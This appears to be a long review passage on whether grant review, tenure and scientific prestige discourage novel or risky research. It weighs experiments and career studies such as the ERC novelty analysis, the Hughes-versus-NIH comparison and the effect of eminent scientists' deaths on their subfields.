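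Suppose that an old method works 50% of the time and a new one works 60% of the time, though nobody knows the new one's rate. Three groups each try the new method ten times. If they pool their results and give up when it works in fewer than half of the 30 trials, there is a 10% chance that all of them abandon the better method. If each group sees only its own ten trials and follows the same rule, each has a 17% chance of giving up. Keeping the results separate therefore raises the chance that at least one group wrongly gives up to 42%, but lowers the chance that all three do to about 0.5%.

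The advantage depends on the evidence being weak. If the new method worked 80% of the time, 30 pooled trials would almost never mislead anyone, and the groups would do better to share their results. Diversity also has to be temporary, or the community never benefits from the better method. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* concludes from work like this that limiting the spread of misleading evidence can help a group in the long run, but that this does not show exactly how to organise a field. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review covering Zollman, Kitcher and Strevens, attributes many of the benefits in these models to differences between researchers.

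Neural network researchers in the 1970s look much like Zollman's isolated groups. American AI researchers had all read or heard about the same discouraging book, while Kohonen, Fukushima and others worked in different fields, with different colleagues, and kept studying neural networks. Isolation had a drawback there too, since three of them separately developed much the same memory model.

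## How grant reviewers treat novel proposals

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, a panel rejects a proposal to test an idea because the field thinks the idea is probably false. Researchers have looked for similar behaviour in real reviewers by running experiments inside grant competitions and examining funders' records of who won.

### A competition with randomly assigned reviewers

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, redesigned the first round of a real competition at an American medical school. The school asked for ideas about endocrine (hormone-related) disease and received 150 single-author proposals of about six pages each. The twelve best won $2,500 each and a better chance of a share of $1 million in later grants. 142 researchers from the school each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact.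 They didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

The 2,130 scores were very noisy. Knowing which proposal a score belonged to explains only 26% of the variation.

Each proposal got about 14 scores from randomly assigned reviewers with varying knowledge of the subject, so differences in quality between proposals cancel out when experts are compared with non-experts. Reviewers who had published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points lower than those who hadn't. On a finer measure, which compared the topics of a reviewer's papers with those of the proposal, the closest reviewers gave scores about one point lower than the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think experts see more of what could go wrong. Rivalry is a less likely reason, since scores rose smoothly with distance and the closest reviewers were not especially hard on novel work.

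The distant reviewers were medical researchers from other specialities. Unlike a symbolic AI researcher judging neural networks, they had no competing method to defend, so the result doesn't show that outsiders are generally kinder.

The evidence on novelty is weaker, because nobody can assign novelty at random. To measure it, a professional librarian labelled each proposal with terms from the standard list that medical libraries use to index papers. Boudreau and colleagues then calculated the share of each proposal's pairs of terms that had never appeared together in some 21 million earlier papers. For example, a proposal labelled "insulin," "sleep," "gut bacteria" and "wearable sensors" has six pairs, so if two of them are new, its novelty is 33%. Real proposals had about 12 terms each, which makes 66 pairs.

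Before any adjustment, the most novel proposals scored 0.25 points lower than the least novel, which could easily be chance. After adjustment for topic, length, the author's record and other factors, the gap was 2.67 points, which is very large on a ten-point scale. Adjustment can legitimately widen the gap, because much-cited authors wrote slightly more novel proposals and also got better scores, which would hide a penalty for novelty. But the adjusted figure comes from only 689 scores, all for proposals from the school's own staff. At about 14 scores each, that is roughly 50 proposals. With so few, a long list of adjustments can change the estimate a lot, so its direction is easier to believe than its size.

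The penalty also fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. At the lower end of the novelty scale, scores rose with novelty, so reviewers seem to have preferred moderate novelty. They disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, which counts against the common explanation that novel proposals lose because they split committees.

### Seeing other reviewers' scores

Reviewers in that experiment worked alone, but most committees discuss proposals and let members revise their scores. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded*, studied the effect in two more medical competitions, one for computational approaches to health problems and one on the microbes that live in the human body. In all, 369 reviewers judged 97 proposals. Each reviewer gave a score, and then most of them saw a range of scores, such as "1–3," which supposedly came from other reviewers.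 The researchers had made these scores up, so they carried no information about the proposal. The reviewers could then change their own score. (In a small control group, reviewers saw only their own scores again, and nobody changed anything.)

Reviewers seemed to give criticism more weight than praise. Compared with reviewers who saw scores in line with their own, those who saw lower scores lowered their own by 0.76 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45.

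This comparison isn't quite fair, though. Reviewers who began with a very high score could see only lower scores, and those who began with a very low score could see only higher ones, so the two groups differed in their first scores. Lane and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for the 430 reviews with middling first scores, where the other scores could go either way. The changes were then −0.63 and +0.56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they compared only reviewers who had given the same first score, the gap was 0.16, and when they also compared each reviewer's changes across proposals, it was 0.40. Lower scores had a larger effect than higher ones in every comparison, but the difference may be small.

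In the second competition, one reviewer lowered a proposal's score from 5 to 3 after seeing scores of "1–3," explaining that they had now noticed the study could not rule out another cause for its results. When reviewers saw scores lower than their own, 85% of their comments were about the proposal's merits, and many pointed out faults. Reviewers who saw higher scores were more likely to write that they stood by their judgement.

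None of this measures novelty or risk. Lane and colleagues argue that discussion favours proposals with few weaknesses over those with great strengths. That would favour safe projects if risky proposals have more visible weaknesses than others. They probably do, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Whether scientists mind disagreement

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked 313 biomedical scientists who had held grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to act as the official who decides what to fund after the reviews are in. In each of four rounds, the scientists ranked a different set of four projects after seeing each project's real title and 30 invented scores.

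Like the NIH, the scientists cared mostly about the average score, but among projects with the same average they tended to prefer those that reviewers disagreed about more. They would accept an average 0.1 points worse in exchange for one more unit of variance (the average squared distance of the scores from their mean).

This is enough to reverse some decisions. At the NIH, a proposal with four 1s and a 7 ranks below one with five 2s because its average is 0.2 points worse. But its variance is (4 × 1.2² + 4.8²)/5 = 5.76, which is worth about 0.58 points to these scientists, so on average they would probably choose the contested proposal. The choice would be closer than the arithmetic suggests, because they also preferred a few unusually good scores to a few unusually bad ones, and the 7 is unusually bad.

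When Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to four sets of scores from experiments, about 5% of the funding decisions changed. So averaging does some harm to contested proposals, but it can't be the main reason for any conservatism at the NIH.

Two of the results seem to contradict the other experiments. Low scores counted no more heavily than high ones, whereas Lane and colleagues found that criticism had more influence. Scientists whose own research was close to a project were more tolerant of disagreement about it, whereas close reviewers gave lower scores in Boudreau and colleagues' competition. The second contradiction may not be real, because an expert can find more faults in a proposal and still be more willing to overrule others' objections to it.

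Carson and colleagues asked another 250 scientists to choose four of ten projects, then told them there was money for only three. The project they dropped tended to be more contested than the ones they kept. When there was money for a fifth, they showed no particular preference for contested projects. This partly supports Francis Collins, a former NIH director, who said the agency's review becomes more conservative when funds are tight.

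Only about 9% of the invited scientists finished the experiment, and no real money was at stake. A more serious limit is that disagreement among reviewers is different from risk. Reviewers can all agree that a project is a long shot, or disagree about a routine one. The experiment shows that scientists will back a controversial project when looking at a table of scores, but it doesn't show that they like projects that will probably fail.

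### The European Research Council

The European Research Council (ERC), which the European Union set up in 2007 to fund basic research, is a good place to look for reviewers willing to take risks. Its motto was "high risk/high gain", it told its panels not to avoid risk, and its grants averaged about €2 million over five years. Between 2007 and 2013 it received about 43,000 applications and funded a little over 10% of them. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, analysed a sample of about 10,000. Reinhilde Veugelers had sat on the ERC's governing council, and the ERC supplied the data.

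The researchers did not have the text of the proposals, so they scored the novelty of the applicants' papers from the previous five years. A paper counted as novel if its reference list included two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and it scored higher if those journals were usually cited alongside very different journals. About 14% of applicants had at least one paper among the most novel 1% in its field.

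Applicants with a highly novel paper won grants about as often as everyone else. But they were more likely to have a paper among the most cited 1%, and applicants with such a paper succeeded about twice as often as the average. Among applicants with similar citations, numbers of papers, fields and countries, those with a highly novel paper were less likely to win a grant. The estimate implies that a 10% chance would fall to about 7%. This was also true of highly cited applicants, although those with a highly novel paper still did better than applicants with neither kind of paper.

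Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reported that the ERC had failed to support applicants with novel records. Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, replied there that such applicants had only "a slightly lower success rate," and that the researchers behind the finding had not seen the proposals or the panels' comments. She suspected that many of these applicants worked across two fields, which makes them hard for a single panel to judge. She added that the ERC had stopped considering feasibility in the first step of evaluation because doing so was counterproductive for high-risk projects.

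The drop from 10% to 7% is nearly a third of the grants these applicants might have won, so "slightly" understates it. Leptin's point about crossing fields is stronger, because a measure based on unusual pairs of journals will pick out people who work between disciplines, and panels may have trouble with them for reasons unrelated to risk. In the journal version of the study, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), the penalty was greatest for early-career applicants and for those at less prestigious institutions.

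Veugelers and colleagues also looked at what applicants published afterwards. Early-career applicants who reached the final stage and lost produced fewer highly novel papers, while the winners produced slightly more. The researchers cautiously suggest that the losers had learned that novelty isn't rewarded. If so, individual researchers are responding to the pressure to choose safe projects. But the losers also had less money, which may have made novel work harder to afford. The effect didn't appear among senior applicants, or when the researchers counted the most novel 5% of papers instead of the most novel 1%.

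Results from other funders look similar. Carayol and Lanoë, whom Veugelers and colleagues cite, found that researchers with novel records were more likely to apply to French programmes for new areas, but no more likely to win. Veugelers and colleagues report that in a Swiss programme for breakthrough research, such researchers were more likely to apply and less likely to win. This weakens some funders' claim that researchers don't propose risky work. In Australia, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua studied more than 18,000 proposals and found that the more disciplines a proposal crossed, the lower its chances of being funded.

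Funding agency staff, as well as review committees, can be cautious about novel proposals. The US National Science Foundation once had a scheme in which its own officers could fund high-risk projects without outside review, and Wagner and Alexander found that the officers routinely used only a small part of the available money. In their review of this literature, Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers treat applicants, panel members and agencies as separate sources of caution. Two of them also worked on the ERC study, so their review is not an independent check on it.

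### Why novelty measures disagree

Veugelers and colleagues repeated their analysis with a second measure, based on how rarely two journals are cited together instead of whether the pairing is new. Two journals might be popular enough that 40 papers a year should cite both by chance. If only four do, a paper that cites both is highly unusual on the second measure but has no novelty on the first, because earlier papers had already cited both. The correlation between having a top-scoring paper on one measure and having one on the other was only 0.20, and the penalty was smaller on the second measure.

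Measuring a proposal's novelty by its keywords can give a different result from measuring it by its references. A proposal to apply a familiar laboratory technique to a disease where nobody has tried it may contain several new pairs of terms while citing journals that researchers often cite together.

All three measures would also miss the kind of unpopular work that Hinton did. By 2000 there were many papers on neural networks for recognising images, so a new proposal on the subject would have used familiar terms, cited familiar journals and scored low on novelty. A proposal to apply support vector machines to a new problem would probably have scored higher, although it was a much more fashionable choice. These studies can show whether reviewers dislike new combinations, but they provide little evidence of how reviewers treat an old idea that has gone out of favour.

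### Bias or lower quality

Reviewers may mark novel proposals down because the proposals are worse. Many combinations are new because sensible researchers didn't expect them to work. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, since they had no independent measure of each proposal's quality. Veugelers and colleagues used citations as a proxy for applicants' quality, but novel papers take longer to collect citations, so applicants who wrote them may have been better than their records suggested.

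In the long run, highly novel papers get more citations on average than other papers, though they are also more likely to end up among the least cited. The higher average seems to suggest that reviewers undervalue novel work, but it includes only projects that led to a published paper. If novel projects more often fail to produce one, the average overstates how well they do because of survivorship bias.

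Researchers could be under pressure to choose safe projects even if reviewers aren't biased. A panel could judge every proposal correctly and still choose a poor set, as Kitcher's chemists did when they all used X-rays. If each novel proposal is slightly worse than each conventional one, fair scoring will reject all the novel ones. Evidence of fair scoring would therefore show that reviewers aren't prejudiced, but not that the system supports enough unusual work.

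One way to test for bias against novelty is to send reviewers two versions of the same proposal, one presenting the method as standard and the other as a departure from normal practice. Because the science is identical, any difference in scores must come from the presentation. This would show how reviewers react to the appearance of novelty, though a proposal that can pass for standard is probably not very radical.

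Another way to test for bias against novel proposals is to follow projects that barely won funding. If a funder supports everything scoring 7 or more out of 10, and reviewers take a point off novel proposals, then a novel proposal that scores 7 deserved an 8. Novel projects that barely won funding should therefore turn out better, on average, than conventional ones that did. If reviewers are fair, the two groups should do equally well. Funders could learn more by also supporting some rejected proposals at random, which lotteries partly do.

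These comparisons need many projects and long follow-up. If most of the value of novel research comes from a few great successes, a sample of several hundred grants might include one or none, and the result would depend on which. A funder that had backed neural networks in 1995 and checked the results after five years would have concluded that its reviewers had been too generous.

According to Carson and colleagues, the NIH has been unwilling to give researchers individual reviewers' scores, and the National Science Foundation is similarly reluctant. Outsiders therefore can't check whether proposals that divided those agencies' reviewers turned out better than proposals that all the reviewers moderately liked.

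## Career records and surveys of researchers

Funding agencies keep most reviewers' scores confidential, but papers, citations and job titles are public, and social scientists have used them to follow thousands of careers. If these records contain little risky work, adventurous researchers may have been denied tenure more often (selection), or they may have switched to safe projects to keep their jobs (response). Suppose 100 people start as professors, half of them cautious and half adventurous, and universities give tenure to 40 of the cautious ones and 20 of the adventurous ones. Two-thirds of the tenured professors are then cautious, even though nobody has changed how they work. Selection and response produce similar publication records but need different remedies. Giving the remaining professors more freedom would help with response, but it wouldn't bring back the 30 adventurous people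 who left.

### What unusual papers earn

Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans estimated the rewards for unusual work in biomedical chemistry in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*. They used about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a US government index of medical papers that lists the chemicals each paper discusses. They counted a link between two chemicals whenever both appeared in the same paper. A link could repeat one from an earlier year, connect two known chemicals for the first time, or involve a chemical that no earlier paper had mentioned.

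Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links were repeats, 12.4% were new connections between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved new chemicals. These proportions hardly changed over the 25 years, although the number of untried pairs grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones. Most untried pairs are surely useless, but scientists seem not to have responded to the growth in the number of things they could try.

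The unusual papers earned more citations on average, and their citations also varied more. The last column below shows how often each kind of project would have to end in a paper to earn as much, on average, as a conventional project that does so 90% of the time:

| Kind of paper | Average citations | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only known links | 8.38 | 90% |
| At least one new link, no new chemical | 11.00 | 69% |
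| At least one new chemical | 12.90 | 58% |

Foster and colleagues think that unusual projects fail more often than this, so a scientist who cared only about citations would do conventional work. They are guessing, because MEDLINE has no record of failed projects. If a project on a new link succeeded 75% of the time, it would be the better choice, and scientists seeking citations would have reason to do unusual work. But the calculation is per project, not per year, so a new chemical that took twice as long to study would be a much worse choice than the table suggests.

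To explain why anyone takes these risks, Foster and colleagues studied the winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry. The winners' papers contained new links and new chemicals more often than other scientists' papers, so the hope of great recognition may make the risk worthwhile. But a list of prize winners has survivorship bias, and some winners may have become bolder only after becoming famous.

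Even when unusual work earns more citations, they may arrive too late to help. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, measured a paper's novelty by the new pairs of journals it cited, as Veugelers and Stephan later did for applicants to the European Research Council. About 11% of papers were novel in this sense (NBER, *Bias against Novelty in Science*). According to two summaries of the work, LSE's *Bias against novelty in science* (2016) and VoxEU's *Bias against novelty in science*, moderately novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited for the first few years, and became clearly more likely to be there only after at least nine years.

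A paper published in the third year of a six-year tenure clock has three years of citations when its author comes up for tenure. At that point, a moderately novel paper will probably look worse than a conventional one that eventually gets fewer citations, even to a committee with no prejudice against new ideas. The committee could avoid this mistake by reading the paper, but outsiders on hiring and promotion panels often rely on the journal's name. This also puts novel work at a disadvantage, because highly novel papers appeared in journals with Impact Factors (the average number of citations per article) 18% lower than those of journals that published comparable papers.

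Wang and colleagues suspect that leading journals are reluctant to accept novel papers. A paper that joins two specialities may also go to a smaller journal because its readers are there. Only records of submissions and rejections could show which explanation is right, and journals rarely publish them.

### Changing topic

Researchers can also take up work that is ordinary for science but new to them. In a 2025 paper in Nature, Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far people move by comparing the journals cited in a researcher's new paper with those cited in their earlier ones. The scale runs from 0 (the same mix of journals) to 1 (no journals in common). If someone's earlier papers cited journals A and B equally and a new one cites B and C equally, the move scores 0.5. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new papers had, which Hill and colleagues called the "pivot penalty."

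An evaluator for The Unjournal (2025), which commissions public reviews of research, praised the quality of the data and how widely the method could apply. The evaluator also thought that the paper had neglected the benefits of moving, and that the rewards might come later, as they do for novel papers. People may also move because their old topic is failing, and would have written weaker papers wherever they went. Hill and colleagues partly dealt with this by looking at the Covid-19 pandemic, which drew researchers into a new subject whether or not their old one was going well, and they found the penalty there too. The penalty could arise without prejudice, since a newcomer knows less than the people already working on a subject.

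Staying with one topic also seems to benefit researchers. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compares each researcher with the same researcher at other times, so lasting differences in talent can't explain the result. When researchers were one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) more specialised than usual, their papers had 25.7% more impact. The benefit shrank as careers went on but never became a loss. The comparison can't show whether specialisation or success came first, because people may concentrate on a topic when it is already going well.

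The same doubt applies to *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, which found that highly productive scientists changed topic less often than others during their first 12 years and more often after that. This may be because established scientists are freer to move, as the pressure claim would predict. But the paper also suggests that some scientists may switch often early in their careers because their topics are dull or too difficult.

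In January 2026, Evans and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of 41 million papers, sorted by whether the research used AI. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports that scientists who used AI published over three times as many papers and advanced faster in their careers, while AI favoured established fields over new ones. Productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, so the tools may not account for the whole difference in output, but scientists are still rewarded for choosing fields where the tools work well.

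Selection against people who change discipline begins as early as PhD admissions, where *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants from other disciplines were less likely to get in. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage. Students admitted to a new discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional papers.

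That last result counts against the view that admissions committees are prejudiced. If committees had rejected good applicants merely for changing subject, those admitted would have had to be unusually strong and should have done better than their classmates. They did no better at research and were less likely to finish. Departments may also have given them less help once they arrived, in which case the committees were predicting how their own colleagues would treat these students.

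### Before and after tenure

Tenure is a useful test of whether pressure leads researchers to choose safe projects, because that pressure drops sharply on a known date. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 American professors in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before tenure to five years after.

Faculty members' output rose steeply and usually peaked in the year before tenure. Afterwards it stayed near the peak in laboratory subjects such as biology and chemistry, and fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. Very few people stopped publishing. The rise stopped at tenure whether people got it six years after their PhD or fourteen, so age can't be the main reason. Tripodi and colleagues also looked at people with similar PhDs who had moved to Europe, worked in government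 laboratories or had not got tenure, and none of these groups showed the same change in output. This is good evidence that researchers respond to the tenure deadline, at least in how much they publish.

After tenure, about two-thirds of the researchers took up at least one new topic and about a third dropped an old one, though nearly everyone kept at least one. Their papers also became more novel, as measured by how unusual the combinations of journals they cited were, but fewer were among the 5% most cited in their subfield and year. Their most cited paper tended to come before tenure, whereas for researchers outside the tenure system it was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers.

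Professors' work became more novel after tenure, but it is less clear that job security caused the change. Novelty rose gradually, without the sharp break at tenure seen in output. Professors also gain experience, money and students over those years, any of which might lead them to try unusual things. Tripodi and colleagues describe the relationship as correlational.

The fall in highly cited papers could have happened because professors took risks that mostly failed, had less time for research, or did worse work. Some of the fall may be due to delay, since novel papers are slow to attract citations and the last papers in the sample came out only a few years before the analysis. The new topics don't seem to have been the main problem, because papers written after tenure were more likely to be highly cited if they were on new topics than if they continued old ones. However, this comparison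 is based on the roughly 5,000 professors who managed to start a new topic, and it leaves out attempts that produced nothing.

Because the study compares the same people before and after tenure, selection can't explain the difference. But the study includes only researchers who received tenure. Someone who spent six years on an unusual idea, published little and lost the job is not in the sample. Even if universities had refused tenure to most of the adventurous candidates, those who received it might still have become a little more adventurous afterwards, and the study would have found the same result.

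### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Earlier studies had found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept major new theories. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, asked instead what happens to ordinary biomedical research when a leading figure dies.

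"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examined 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still doing research. For each paper a scientist had led in the last five years of life, software found papers by any author with similar titles, abstracts and keywords. Each of the resulting 3,076 clusters counted as a small subfield.

Subfields usually grow and then fade, so simply comparing them before and after a star's death would be misleading. Azoulay and colleagues therefore matched each subfield with others whose star was alive. They started from papers published in the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, and led by a star within five years of the same age. For example, the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, one of the deceased stars, published a paper on yeast in Science in 1998. One of its ten matches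 was a paper on hepatitis C, published in Science the same year and led by the biophysicist Alan Perelson.

The method then compares the changes in the two groups. Suppose scientists who had never written a paper with the star publish 10 papers a year in each kind of subfield. If their output falls to 8 where the star is alive and to 8.7 where the star has died, the death has raised their output by about 9% over what it would otherwise have been. These numbers are invented, but the real effect was 8.6%. The star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield. Within five years, the extra papers from scientists who had never written with the star had made up for that loss.

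The additional papers from people who had not worked with the star were mostly good ones:

| Citations, compared with papers of the same year | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are small enough to be due to chance, but the last three are not. The authors were mostly scientists from other subfields who had published little or nothing in this one. They worked on its central questions, but drew on newer research and papers from outside the subfield, and relied less on the star's own work. They did not overturn what was known, and Azoulay and colleagues compare their effect to many small revolutions.

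The stars don't seem to have been directly blocking rivals' grants and papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on a panel that reviewed grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to compete with someone so eminent. Entry rose by about 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median star, and by about 4%, which could be chance, after the death of one with fewer.

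The star's co-authors may have had more direct control over entry. Entry rose by about 14% in subfields where none of them had served on grant panels, but there was no sign of an increase where some had. Very few subfields were in the group with panel members, so its estimate is imprecise, and the two groups probably differed in other ways. The main result is firmer. Researchers can't choose a field in anticipation of its leader's sudden death, so selection is much less of a worry here than in the studies of tenure or topic change.

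In the study, outsiders respond to prestige, which is a different pressure from grants and tenure. An outsider may stay away from a field without ever having a proposal rejected, so reviewers' scores would not reveal the effect. The finding also makes persistence look less attractive, because an eminent researcher who defends an idea for decades may be keeping better ideas out, even without meaning to. But biomedical research consists of many small subfields with clear leaders, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the result to sciences organised differently.

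### What researchers say they would do

Surveys can cover research that was never done. The most quoted results come from Fast Grants, a private programme that raised over $50 million for Covid-19 research in 2020 and made its first awards within 48 hours. Its organisers later surveyed the scientists they had funded and reported in a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* that 78% would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. In that case, 81% said their research would become more ambitious, 62% said they would work outside their usual field, and 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that others thought unlikely.

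The organisers took this as proof that scientists themselves don't want to be cautious. The last figure is the most relevant to the claim that researchers are pressured into safe projects, and it is a minority. It is easy to say that one would be more ambitious, and an ambitious project may still be conventional. The question was also about freedom to spend existing money, so the answers don't show what longer or more secure funding would do.

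The sample was also unusual. The programme made over 260 grants from more than 6,000 applications, so the respondents were at most a few hundred people chosen by its reviewers. The article doesn't give the number who answered. The respondents all ran their own laboratories and were already working on Covid-19, and many were at leading universities. They had just received fast, flexible funding from the people surveying them.

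In the same survey, 64% of respondents said the work would not have happened without a Fast Grant, but the organisers thought it quite possible that most would have found the money eventually. Even honest people may overestimate how differently they would have behaved in other circumstances, which is a reason for some caution about the survey's hypothetical questions.

*Money, Time, and Grant Design* has a much broader sample, drawn from professors in all major fields at 150 American universities. Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham asked each professor to imagine receiving a grant of randomly chosen size and length and to say how it would change their work. Because the grants were random, differences in the answers must come from the grant rather than from the kind of person who seeks it. To check that people answered honestly, Myers and Tham compared reported salaries with public records where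 these existed, and the two agreed well.

Changing a grant's length or size by 15–30%, about as much as funders realistically might, moved the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but this effect was just as small. The average professor would give up about $50,000 of a grant to make it a year longer, and valued 1% more money nearly four times as much as 1% more time.

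These results conflict with the Fast Grants survey less than they seem to. Myers and Tham described only grants that could be spent on any research project, so they didn't test the freedom that the Fast Grants recipients said they wanted. Together the surveys suggest that scientists care more about being able to change their plans than about having a few more years to carry them out. A better test would offer half the respondents a hypothetical grant tied to a plan and the other half a grant of the same size without one.

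*New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023), another analysis based on a national survey, found that professors who spent more of their time raising money thought their research was riskier. Many of them hold posts in which part of their salary depends on grants, so they may have been thinking of the risk to their income. Professors who took more risks in their personal lives also described their research as riskier, although some people may just like to describe themselves as bold. If the link is real, part of the difference between cautious and adventurous research comes from differences between people, which funding rules cannot change.

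Myers and Tham concluded that grant design affects who applies more than what the winners do. In their survey, professors who were less willing to take risks valued time more relative to money. A funder that lengthened its grants to encourage bold research, and cut their size to pay for it, might therefore attract applicants who are more cautious.

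## Comparisons of funders with looser and tighter terms

Myers and Tham asked professors about hypothetical grants. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2011) examined what scientists did with two real kinds of funding. One was the standard NIH project grant, which typically lasts three to five years. The other was people-based funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which usually appointed a researcher for five years at a time and paid for the whole laboratory.

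The institute does drop people, but slowly. It ended 15.5% of appointments after the first term and 28% of the rest after the second. How much an investigator had published made no detectable difference to the first decision but did matter for the second. Those who lost their posts got two more years of funding while they looked for other support. An idle researcher could perhaps go unnoticed for one term but probably not for two. This partly solves the problem in Gross and Bergstrom's second model, where researchers who are paid even when they fail can blame bad luck.

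### Matching the Hughes investigators

Hughes investigators are already stars when they join. Azoulay and colleagues had no list of the candidates whom the institute narrowly turned down, so they compared the investigators with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who worked in the same subfields but still needed NIH grants. The 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 already had an average of 8.5 papers among the most cited 1% in the life sciences, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners.

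To make the groups comparable, the researchers estimated each scientist's chance of a Hughes appointment from factors such as highly cited papers, NIH funding and career age. They gave each prize winner a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is that chance, so a prize winner with a 50% chance counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. They dropped four Hughes investigators whose records no prize winner could match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of an appointment. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

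This is how much the Hughes investigators' output rose, compared with that of the prize winners:

| Papers | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19% | 39% |
| Most cited 25% | 24% | 31% |
| Most cited 5% | 34% | 55% |
| Most cited 1% | 44% | 97% |

The doubling in the last row, which people usually quote, is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 23% to 215%. The unweighted figures are probably too low, because the institute tends to appoint people after unusually good years, and some decline afterward would be normal. Despite these uncertainties, the gain is largest for the most cited papers. The two groups published at much the same rate for about three years, and the gap opened only after four or five. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* notes that the institute has since lengthened its terms from five years to seven.

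The flops are more informative than the hits, because a funder that merely picked talented people should get more hits without more flops. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a flop if it ranked lower for its year than anything the scientist had written before the appointment. Hughes investigators had 35% more flops, but they also published more papers of every kind. In the two weighted comparisons where flops and total output can be compared like for like, flops rose by 31% and 37% while total output rose by 26% and 25%, so flops made up only a slightly larger share of their work. Before any adjustment, both groups averaged about 3.5 flops per scientist. The evidence that Hughes investigators took more risks is therefore weaker than the evidence that they had more successes. The data also leave out projects that never led to a paper, which may include most of the failures.

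Both groups largely changed topics, the Hughes investigators somewhat more than the prize winners. About 8.5% of the library subject terms on a Hughes investigator's later papers had appeared on their earlier ones, against 10.4% for the prize winners, and the difference remained after the weighting. The Hughes investigators' terms were also newer, by less than 3%, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

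Hughes investigators can still apply for NIH grants, and between 2003 and 2008 NIH reviewers gave their applications worse scores than the prize winners' (an average of 178 against 162, where 100 is best and 500 worst). Azoulay and colleagues see this as support for the view that NIH review discourages exploration, but they concede that people with Hughes money may put less effort into their applications.

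### How far matching answers the selection objection

The institute's results may reflect its choice of exceptional people rather than its funding terms. Weighting adjusts for differences visible in scientists' records, and comparing scientists with their own past adjusts for fixed traits such as ambition. Self-selection is also less of a concern than usual, because universities nominate the candidates and each can nominate only a few.

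The remaining possible explanation is the judges' skill. They read the finalists' plans closely and may recognise people who are about to do something new before it shows in their papers. Those people would have branched out anyway. Azoulay and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, though they doubt that the Hughes judges are better at spotting such people than the similar panels that award the prizes.

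Even if the appointment caused the change, freedom may not have been the reason. Hughes investigators have much larger budgets and probably attract better students, and per dollar they publish no more papers than NIH grantees. The study compares funders that differ in both money and terms, so it can't show how much of the gain an NIH grantee would get from looser terms without more money.

### The NIH's own high-risk awards

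The NIH has tried to copy the Hughes approach. Its Director's Pioneer Award funds people with bold ideas and asks for no detailed plan. *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award* (Lal, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) used citations and expert reviewers to judge the impact and originality of work by winners from 2004 to 2006. It compared the 35 winners with Hughes investigators, two sets of ordinary NIH grantees, and finalists who had missed out. According to the White House's *Science* (2026), a report on American research policy, the award's results were comparable to those of the Hughes programme. An NIH briefing on the evaluation noted that Hughes appointments, unlike the Pioneer Award, can be renewed, which may make long, risky projects more appealing to Hughes investigators.

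Unfunded finalists are a better comparison group than the prize winners in the Hughes study, since the judges who chose the award winners also rated the finalists highly. IDA, the research institute that evaluated these awards, compared 115 winners of the New Innovator Award, which is for early-career scientists, with 120 applicants who had scored well but received nothing. This design handles selection fairly well, but the finalists got neither the money nor the freedom, so it can't separate the effects of the two any better than the Hughes study did.

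Neither evaluation measured risk directly. An expert who reads a project's results and calls them innovative may be judging how well it turned out. The NIH (2021) evaluation of a third scheme, the Transformative Research Awards, assessed whether the winners' work amounted to a paradigm shift, which is very hard to tell after a few years.

### Lotteries among good proposals

A lottery changes how a funder chooses proposals but not the terms the winners get. The argument for it is that reviewers can't reliably rank proposals of similar quality. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian study by Graves and colleagues that simulated assigning different reviewers to the same applications. Of 620 funded grants, 59% sometimes lost in the simulation.

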